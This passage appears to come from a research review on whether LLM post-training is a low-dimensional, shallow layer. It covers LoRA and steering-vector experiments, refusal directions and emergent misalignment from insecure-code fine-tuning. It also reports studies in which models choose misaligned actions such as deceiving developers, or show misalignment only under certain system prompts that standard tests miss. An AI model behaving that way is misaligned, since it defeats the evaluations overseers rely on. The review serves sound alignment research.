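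*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a thinking stage. Researchers scaled up an RL update on the original model with thinking switched off. The model began to write the marker that ends a thinking stage, although it had never opened one, and its accuracy rose towards the level of its thinking mode but not beyond it. In this case, RL seems to have brought out a way of working that the model already had, so the same delta might do little for a recipient that lacks it.

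## Is the effect of post-training low-dimensional?

Moving a delta to another model copies all of it, so a successful transfer can't show that post-training is low-dimensional. Researchers have tested this separately by limiting how many numbers training can adjust, scaling a finished delta up and down, comparing next-token predictions before and after training, and searching for directions in models' activations. "Low-dimensional" means something different in each test. The clearest positive result is that RL on mathematics can succeed when training adjusts very few numbers, especially in models with seven billion weights or more. Supervised training on large datasets needs to adjust more numbers, and an update with few numbers can still act through different directions in different layers.

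### Restricting what training can change

In tests of restricted training, an effect is low-dimensional if a model can learn it while the optimizer adjusts only a few numbers. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each. In RL on GSM8K and MATH, a rank-1 update to the Llama 3.1 8B base model reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within experimental noise.

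They explain this by counting information. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit per answer, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supply at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 update to this model has about three million parameters, which is more than enough to store them. Supervised training supplies roughly one bit per token, so a long answer supplies far more than one bit. On large datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, low-rank updates kept pace with full training at first and then fell behind, though higher-rank updates kept up for longer. The dimension an update needs therefore depends on how much information the training data supplies, and isn't a fixed property of post-training.

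Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained much smaller updates. Their method replaces each weight matrix W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the strongest directions of W itself, each P is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one. With 13 numbers, RL brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 numbers the scores were 95% and 84%. The paper's text puts the untrained model at 76%, but its results table has 88.2%, so the gain from 13 numbers could be 15 points or only three.

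The success of such small updates shows that good solutions are common. In three-dimensional space, a random line will usually cross a large surface but miss a curve. Likewise, a nearly random 13-dimensional slice through the space of possible weights is likely to contain a good solution only if there are many of them. The smallest number of dimensions that works is the task's intrinsic dimension. A low intrinsic dimension doesn't mean that ordinary training changes the weights in only that many directions.

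*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) froze every weight and trained one steering vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations at every token. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 131,000 trained numbers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restricted training to setting weights to zero. Every weight in one type of feed-forward matrix got a trainable score, which at first scales the weight down and by the end determines whether it is kept or deleted.

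The table compares RL under these restrictions with full RL training. "Six tests" is an average over six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to competition problems.

| What training could change | Model | Test | Before RL | Restricted | Full | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Six tests | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| 196 numbers | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Six tests | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
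| 196 numbers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six tests | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| 100,352 numbers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six tests | 37.2 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 80% |
| One vector per layer | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 100% |
| One vector per layer | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 88% |
| Rank-1 LoRA | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 60.3 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 101% |
| A random 0.05% of weights | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 60.3 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 99% |
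| Deleting weights | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 60.3 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 101% |
| Deleting weights | Qwen2.5 3B | Six tests | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.4 | 64% |
| Deleting weights | Qwen3 30B | Six tests | 49.4 | 58.5 | 58.4 | 101% |

Morris and colleagues took their "before" and "full" scores from another team's paper, so the first four rows are less well controlled than the rest.

These updates are small in different senses. Thirteen shared numbers can alter nearly every weight in the matrices they act on. Deletion alters fewer than 0.05% of the weights, but the compressed list of which ones takes 8.4 megabytes for Llama 3 8B, compared with 26 bytes for the 13 numbers. The deletions also point in many directions. Lu and colleagues measured stable rank, the squared size of an update divided by the squared size of its strongest direction, and got averages of 66 to 93, against 1 to 2 for LoRA. On Llama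 3 8B, rank-1 LoRA, deletion and a random 0.05% of the weights all matched full training, so no single small set of weights or directions seems to be essential.

### Where the restriction costs accuracy

Smaller models lose more from deletion. On GSM8K, the 1B Llama model scored 54.4 with deletion and 60.5 with full training, a gap that had closed by the 8B model.

Zhang, Zhu and Lee (2026), in *Hybrid-LoRA*, found that LoRA did worse than full RL on harder problems. After full RL, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored 46.0 on AIME 2024 and 63.8 on programming problems. A version that mostly used LoRA scored 40.7 and 59.6, even though it trained 10% of the matrices in full. Choosing that 10% by a better measure raised the scores to 43.3 and 62.7. Zhang and colleagues used a single learning rate for LoRA, while Thinking Machines searched for the best one, so tuning may explain part of the gap.

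*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Qwen3-8B was trained on 2,700 conversations about insurance claims, in which it had to follow a multi-step procedure. A judge model scored its task success at 4.47 after full training and 2.10 after LoRA training at rank 128. The paper concludes that such knowledge needs a high-rank change, but that doesn't follow from these scores. A rank-128 update to this model has about 350 million numbers, while the conversations would contain only about ten million bits even at 4,000 tokens each. By Thinking Machines' estimate, the update had more than enough capacity, so the failure may come from how LoRA trains.

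High-rank LoRA can fail for that reason. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), RL on Qwen3 8B with difficult mathematics problems gave 79.3% accuracy at ranks 1 and 4, 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. A rank-128 update can represent anything that a rank-1 update can, so a lack of capacity can't explain the collapse. The collapse isn't inevitable at that rank, since *SRPO* (2026), which uses a different training method, reports that rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on AIME 2024.

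### Compressing a finished update

Restricted training shows that a small update can work, but ordinary training may still rely on a large one. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) tests this possibility by running full RL, then keeping only a rank-1 part of the update. On MATH-500, the compressed model nearly matched the fully trained one, and with three RL algorithms it could outperform it. Early in training, the compressed model was slightly worse.

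The comparison uses the ratio of the two models' accuracies, which is high whenever the base model already scores well. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports the base model's accuracy, which was 23.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. LoRA updates trained to copy an RL-trained version of that model raised accuracy to 49.5% with 8.7 million parameters and to 48.2% with 688,000, so the smaller update kept about 95% of the larger one's gain. The paper cautions that an update this small may be able to hold what RL learned without being able to learn it from scratch.

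These results are consistent with the high effective rank of AdamW's updates, because RL can make small changes in most of the available directions while only a few of those directions produce nearly all the improvement on mathematics tests. Neither experiment tested whether instruction following or refusals survive the same compression.

### Scaling one delta

İrsoy and colleagues tested 18 models, varying the strength of each model's delta in steps of one-eighth. On tasks with worked examples in the prompt, eleven models did best at half or five-eighths of full strength, none did best above three-quarters, and Mixtral 8x22B did best at zero, which is the plain base model.

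| Model | Base | Full strength | Best mixture | Best strength | Change in win rate on open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 0.375 | −6.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |

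The last column shows the difference between the best mixture and the full-strength model, in percentage points. For larger models, an intermediate strength often improved task scores with little loss in win rate. At a strength of 0.625, Llama 3 70B scored 4.9% higher on the tasks than at full strength and lost no more than 1% of its win rate, both in relative terms. The gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best of nine strengths using the same tasks they report scores on.

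A straight line connects any two models of the same shape, however complicated the difference between them, so the experiment's single adjustable number doesn't show that post-training is one-dimensional. The experiment does show that the delta's effects respond differently to its strength. The score with worked examples usually peaked partway along the line, while the win rate was usually highest at or near full strength. One multiplier can't maximize both, just as it couldn't separate Llama 2 Chat's refusals from its habit of answering in English.

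### Where the outputs change

Post-training might also be called low-dimensional if it changes a model's predictions at only a few places in a text. In 2023 Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues compared base models with their chat versions and found that the two usually ranked the same next token first, and that most of the differences were stylistic. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for RLVR.

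They had RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B write solutions to AIME 2024 problems, then gave the same text to the base model. At each position they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical and at most about 0.69. The divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for a model trained with SimpleRL, a conservative RL recipe, and at more than 83% for one trained with DAPO, which allows larger changes. SFT changed the predictions at many more positions.

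Even where the predictions differed substantially, RL mostly reordered tokens that were already likely under the base model. The RL model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL.

To test whether the differing positions mattered, the researchers had one model write each solution and used the other model's token only where the divergence between the two exceeded a threshold. The table gives the average number of tokens this changed per solution.

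| Model writing the solution | Tokens taken from | Tokens changed | Share of solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| SimpleRL model | Base | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO model | Base | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A small share of the tokens therefore accounts for the whole gain in accuracy. But the experiment chose where to intervene by running both models at every position, so it used the RL model's predictions throughout the solution, including where the two models agreed. A few hundred well-placed token choices also contain a lot of information if they depend on the problem.

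Changing few tokens doesn't imply changing few weights or directions either. SFT updates nearly every stored weight, yet a chat model can still agree with its base on most tokens. Conversely, a steering vector is a single direction but acts at every position in the text. RLVR makes a smaller change than SFT in both the token comparison and the restricted training.

### Directions inside the model

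A behaviour may also be low-dimensional in the sense that one direction in the model's activations controls it. Researchers reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request, and later work found other directions that also control refusal.

One direction doesn't seem to be enough for reasoning. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used RL to train a steering vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and repeated this for each layer. Most of the vectors helped, but none matched a full set of vectors when the models sampled their answers at random. Several matched it when the models always chose the most likely token, so the shortfall may come partly from how confidently the steered model chooses tokens.

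The vectors also differ from one another. An early vector changes the activations in every later layer, and the change at a later layer is nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. Perpendicular vectors could still have the same effect, so the researchers trained new vectors at two layers, requiring them to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither new vector worked as well as the original.

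The last layer's vector in the Qwen model mainly made the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt of the unmodified model raised its accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. The vector one layer earlier worked mostly through the feed-forward part of the final layer and raised the probability of words that describe steps in a calculation. The improvement in mathematics therefore includes more than one kind of change.

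Sinii and colleagues then moved full sets of vectors between related models. As a share of the gain that each recipient got from vectors of its own, the results were:

| Vectors trained on | Added to | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B base | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B base | 74% |
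| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −34% |

All these updates have the same simple form, one vector per layer, but some transferred almost completely and one made its recipient worse.

### Weight change and internal change

The size of a weight change poorly predicts where a model's internal organisation changes. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared six base models with their reasoning-trained versions. They recorded activations at 11 points in each layer while the models read mathematics problems, and measured how similar the representations were between every pair of points. They then used a method that neuroscientists use to map the cortex to reduce these similarities to one coordinate per point, and looked for layers whose coordinates differed between the base and reasoning-trained versions.

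The movement was greatest in a run of neighbouring layers that made up 15% to 35% of each model, but the weight changes did not peak there. Across twelve comparisons, which included instruction-tuned models, the median rank correlation between the two was −0.014.

To test whether the identified layers mattered, Lee and colleagues copied them from the reasoning model into the matching instruction-tuned model. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on 87 problems from MATH-500, 4.2 on AIME 2024 and 5.1 on AIME 2025. Copying the same number of other layers lowered accuracy on average. Copying the layers around the largest weight changes gave lower accuracy than copying the identified layers in all 18 combinations of model and test.

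The single coordinate per point may miss other internal changes, and accuracy fell in two of the six models on AIME 2024. The result also shows more about where the change is located than about its dimension, because the experiment copied every weight in a run of layers, and even the shortest run contains hundreds of millions of weights.

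## Does successful transfer show that post-training is a separable, shallow layer?

Transfer experiments often serve as evidence that alignment is a thin adjustment to a base model. The argument has three steps:

1. Adding a post-training delta or a logit offset to another model gives that model much of the post-trained behaviour.
2. The effect of post-training therefore doesn't depend on the particular base model.
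3. Post-training is therefore a thin layer over what pretraining built.

Post-training changes do transfer for some behaviours and some pairs of models. Between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, for example, Lin and colleagues' delta closed the whole gap on instruction following, but only a third of the gap on MATH. Successful transfer does not show that post-training is either separable or shallow, however, and the direct evidence for each claim is mixed.

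### From transfer to independence

Weight deltas transfer best between closely related models. The interaction term δᵀHΔ shrinks as the drift δ between the models shrinks, so almost any delta would work there, however deeply it altered the donor. Over longer distances, the result depends heavily on the base. For example, a delta from an early OLMo 2 checkpoint cut a later checkpoint's GSM8K accuracy by 46 points.

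The order in which weight changes are added also doesn't matter, so Huang and colleagues' Traditional Chinese assistant can be described either as a Chinese model with a chat delta added or as Llama 2 Chat with Chinese pretraining added. If its success proved that the chat delta was a shallow layer, it would prove the same about the Chinese pretraining, so it can't show which of the two changes is shallow.

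The same kind of delta has worked on Chinese models, Korean models, models updated with news and newer releases. If its effect relied on fine details of the base, some of these changes should have broken it. This supports the thin-layer view for instruction following under modest changes, but not for unrelated bases, since plain addition needs a shared pretraining run. The best evidence that post-training is independent of the base is Rinaldi and colleagues' ARIADNE, which carried instruction following between separately pretrained Qwen models. But ARIADNE had to fit a new update to each recipient's activations, so the update still depended on the particular base.

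### What a logit offset leaves open

A logit offset copies only a change in token scores. Many different changes to the small model's weights could produce the same scores, so the offset doesn't show whether post-training altered a few weights or all of them.

An offset can also carry the effects of long further pretraining. Liu and colleagues' CodeLlama offset, for example, nearly doubled a recipient model's programming score. Because the method works for large changes as well as small ones, its success doesn't show that a change was small.

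The strongest argument that post-training is a separable, shallow layer is that a 7B donor pair can steer a 70B model, so whatever the pair supplies can't depend on details of the larger model. This is reasonable for tone, refusals and answer format, but the offset closed only about half of the 70B model's gap on GSM8K. The supposedly shallow layer also consists of two 7B models that must run at every token.

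### What the benchmarks miss

Most transfer experiments measure whether a model follows checkable instructions and answers correctly. Alignment is also meant to cover what a model does when, for instance, deceiving its developers would help it reach a goal. *Alignment Pretraining* gives evidence that performance on these tests and behavior in those situations don't always go together.

The researchers pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices, acting well in one version and badly in the other. The researchers then tested each model on 4,174 scenarios, where it had to choose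 between an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
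| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about aligned AI. Both scored 62% on IFEval, so a researcher using only that benchmark would have concluded that the post-training worked equally well on both.

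A delta from this post-training could not transfer the difference between 34% and 9%, because that difference came from the base models. A defender of the thin-layer view can reply that the view predicts this result, since pretraining settled the model's dispositions and two million conversations changed them only modestly. That reply is strong, but it implies that some of a model's alignment lies outside the layer that transfers.

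Another result is harder to explain if post-training is a thin layer. Before post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%). After identical post-training, it chose them less often. If post-training had shifted both models by the same amount, their order would not have changed. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

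The evidence is limited because the researchers trained each model once, on two-option questions and without RL. Their safety examples mostly concerned misuse by users, not deception or power-seeking by the model. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have narrowed the differences.

### The direct case for shallowness

Defenders don't need transfer experiments to argue that post-training is shallow. Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a more direct argument, which measures how much information it takes to get good performance from a pretrained model. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given weights θ, as

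C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small weight update. Standard Python libraries don't count towards its length. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs, whose lengths are upper bounds on it.

Some of these programs are very small. The base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. No program tested raised a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the best result with the pretrained weights was 67.6%. Pretraining evidently supplied nearly all the information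 these tasks need.

Critics had objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning data, which shouldn't happen if pretraining had already taught the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer by including the performance level in the definition, since a short program may reach a good score even if the best score needs a long one. This answers the objection, but it makes shallowness a matter of degree, and they decline to say how short a program has to be.

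The last gains can require a very long program. SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, needed a program of about 5×10¹⁰ bits to reach its best GSM8K score from the base checkpoint. That is roughly 16 bits per weight, as much as a complete new set of weights. The score was still only 58.4%, compared with 82.8% after its developers' post-training. Some of that gap may come from the post-training data, which included GSM8K's training examples.

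A short program does not imply a separable effect either. Program length is defined relative to one particular θ, so a 545-byte program that works on one base may fail on another. Conversely, a delta can transfer perfectly and still take up gigabytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following. Their results are the best support for the view that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but they didn't test honesty, refusals or behaviour under pressure. They describe models as "adapted" to a task, not "aligned", to avoid confusion with AI safety research.

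### What changes inside the model

Program length doesn't depend on how a model works internally. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals by comparing the activations of base models with those of their post-trained versions. It uses the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families, including versions post-trained only with SFT.

To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave it a true statement, such as one that puts a city in the right country, and a matching false one. They copied one activation at a time from the true run into the false run and measured how far each copy pushed the model towards answering "true". The positions where copying had a large effect were nearly the same in the base and post-trained Llama models, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Some of this agreement may come from the task itself,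 since any model must read the city and the country to judge the statement.

Activations copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but those copied from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones that the base model couldn't use.

The truthfulness direction transferred well from the base model to the Instruct model. Du and colleagues computed this direction for each model by subtracting its average activations on false statements from its average activations on true ones. A classifier built from the base model's direction was almost as accurate on the Instruct model's activations as one built from the Instruct model's own direction, with differences of less than four points on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activations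 also changed its answers about as much as adding the Instruct model's own direction.

Refusal did not transfer in the same way. The researchers derived a refusal direction from the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. They added it while the model answered 100 harmless requests and counted the answers that began with a refusal phrase.

| Model | No direction added | Its own direction | The base model's direction | The SFT model's direction |
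|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% | 98% |

In this test, the base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model but worked fairly well on the SFT model. Du and colleagues' conclusion that the direction transfers poorly is therefore better supported for the Instruct model.

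A defender can reply that the base could already refuse to some extent, since it refused 21% of harmful requests before any post-training. In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues also found that an Instruct model's refusal direction works in its base. The base's later layers could already turn that signal into a refusal, so post-training may mainly have changed what triggers it. This reply is largely right, and it supports the view that pretraining built most of the machinery for refusal. The SFT direction worked on the Instruct model even though a different team had post-trained that model from the same base. The shared base may therefore lead different kinds of post-training to a similar solution, which is a reason to expect the solution to depend on the base.

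Du and colleagues couldn't explain why post-trained models differ from their base models in confidence. They examined "entropy neurons", which adjust how confident a model is without changing which token it ranks first, and found mostly the same ones in the base and post-trained models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, the effect that Nutter and colleagues tried to graft, shows that alignment is not a separate module, because training a model on one narrow subject can damage its alignment more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces it and extends it to incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment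 than obviously wrong advice.

The effect is real but far from universal. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that Betley and colleagues' headline rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen after the fact, while their 48 preregistered questions gave 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained separate versions of 12 open models on insecure and secure code, twice each. Fine-tuning on any code can do some damage, so the difference between the two versions measures the effect of the insecure content. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored on a ten-point alignment scale.

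| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67.

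In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and found no clear link between a model's size and how much its bad behaviour increased on other subjects. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items, excluding items on the training subject, and expressed each increase as a share of the largest possible increase. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed.

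The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Domingues and colleagues' largest model has 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code. On Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, insecure code also produced no misalignment on average in Domingues and colleagues' models. Much of the variation they found came from other datasets. Ministral's score may partly reflect general damage, since the model also lost 6.7 points on capability tests. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may come from LoRA not reaching some of its layers.

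The broad effects of narrow fine-tuning are evidence against a self-contained alignment module, at least in the susceptible models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning changed a model's activations on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The two sets of activations moved in similar directions, and more so when the model had represented the two sets of prompts similarly before fine-tuning. The effects of narrow training seem to spread through representations that different subjects share.

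One of defenders' three replies is that a single thin control would produce broad effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that low-rank updates can cause these effects, and that separately fine-tuned models develop similar directions for misalignment. A direction from one such model could suppress bad behaviour in another. This supports the claim that the change is low-dimensional, but not that it is separable, because a control that training on car maintenance can move isn't isolated from the rest of the model.

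Another reply, defended in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training merely wears away the earlier alignment and exposes the base model underneath. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, as this view predicts, but they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on the most upvoted chemistry answers from an online forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

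But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because two of the models in the table above are base models, with no post-training to erode, and each became significantly misaligned in one of its two runs. If the base model simply resurfaced, a misaligned model should also score like its base on each question. On 320 questions about harm, Zhang and colleagues found that the typical scores of all seven misaligned models they tested differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The average correlation with the pretrained model's scores was 0.30, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The kind of misalignment also depends on the training data. Averaged over the same eight models, insecure code raised discrimination while wrong mathematics raised deception, even though neither produced any misalignment on the original eight questions. However, when Nutter and colleagues grafted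 a harmful update learned on the base onto the post-trained model, it had almost no effect at normal strength.

The remaining reply is that emergent misalignment results from training too long. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill without measurable misalignment. In the other two it kept 75% and 87%. The reply holds on standard tests, but under adversarial prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

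Standard tests can miss this sort of change. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The DeepSeek versions looked aligned on the usual questions at every mixture, but they gave misaligned answers under a system prompt about coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. A recipient that looks aligned on standard questions after a transfer could likewise behave differently in untested contexts.

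### How easily post-training comes undone

The strongest argument for the thin-layer view is that later training often wears away what post-training taught. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the general tendency "elasticity". Pretrained models resist moving away from the patterns they learned in pretraining, and post-trained models tend to return to them.

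Their explanation treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also encode it in few bits, so training on several datasets resembles compressing them together. When the model can't fit everything, the largest dataset gets priority. If a little new data disturbs the balance, they derive that

(size of dataset) × (change in how badly the model fits it)

is about the same for every dataset. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small disturbance would worsen the fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much.

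The theorem describes a model that learns all the datasets together, but real models learn them one after another, and the order matters. Ji and colleagues name a different weakness, their assumption about how probability is spread over the text.

To test resistance, the researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The smallest gap was 0.1719 versus 0.1721, and the largest was 0.2268 versus 0.3229. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so part of the difference may come from earlier checkpoints writing more predictable answers.

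To test the return effect, they trained models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. Models with more positive training wrote more positive reviews at first, but their positivity fell faster and ended lower. A similar test on safe conversation gave the same pattern. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which extends the theory to single training examples, explains that a more strongly aligned model is further from its pretrained state and so is pulled back more strongly. This explains the faster fall but not the lower end point, because a simple return to the pretrained state would bring both groups to the same level.

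These results support the claim that post-training is shallow in the sense of being easy to undo, but they count against the claim that it is independent of the base model. The initial fall was faster in larger models. It was also faster in checkpoints of one small model pretrained on three trillion tokens than in those pretrained on two trillion. The same post-training would therefore last longer on some base models than on others.

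A defender of the shallow-layer view can accept this and say that a thin layer may come off at different speeds on different base models. That is consistent, but behaviour learned before post-training can also be fragile. Nemotron learned from constitutional documents before post-training, and ordinary SFT then undid most of what they had taught it. The effect of the documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, however, survived both post-training and further harmless training. How long a behaviour lasts seems to depend on what the model learned, when it learned it, and what it learned next.
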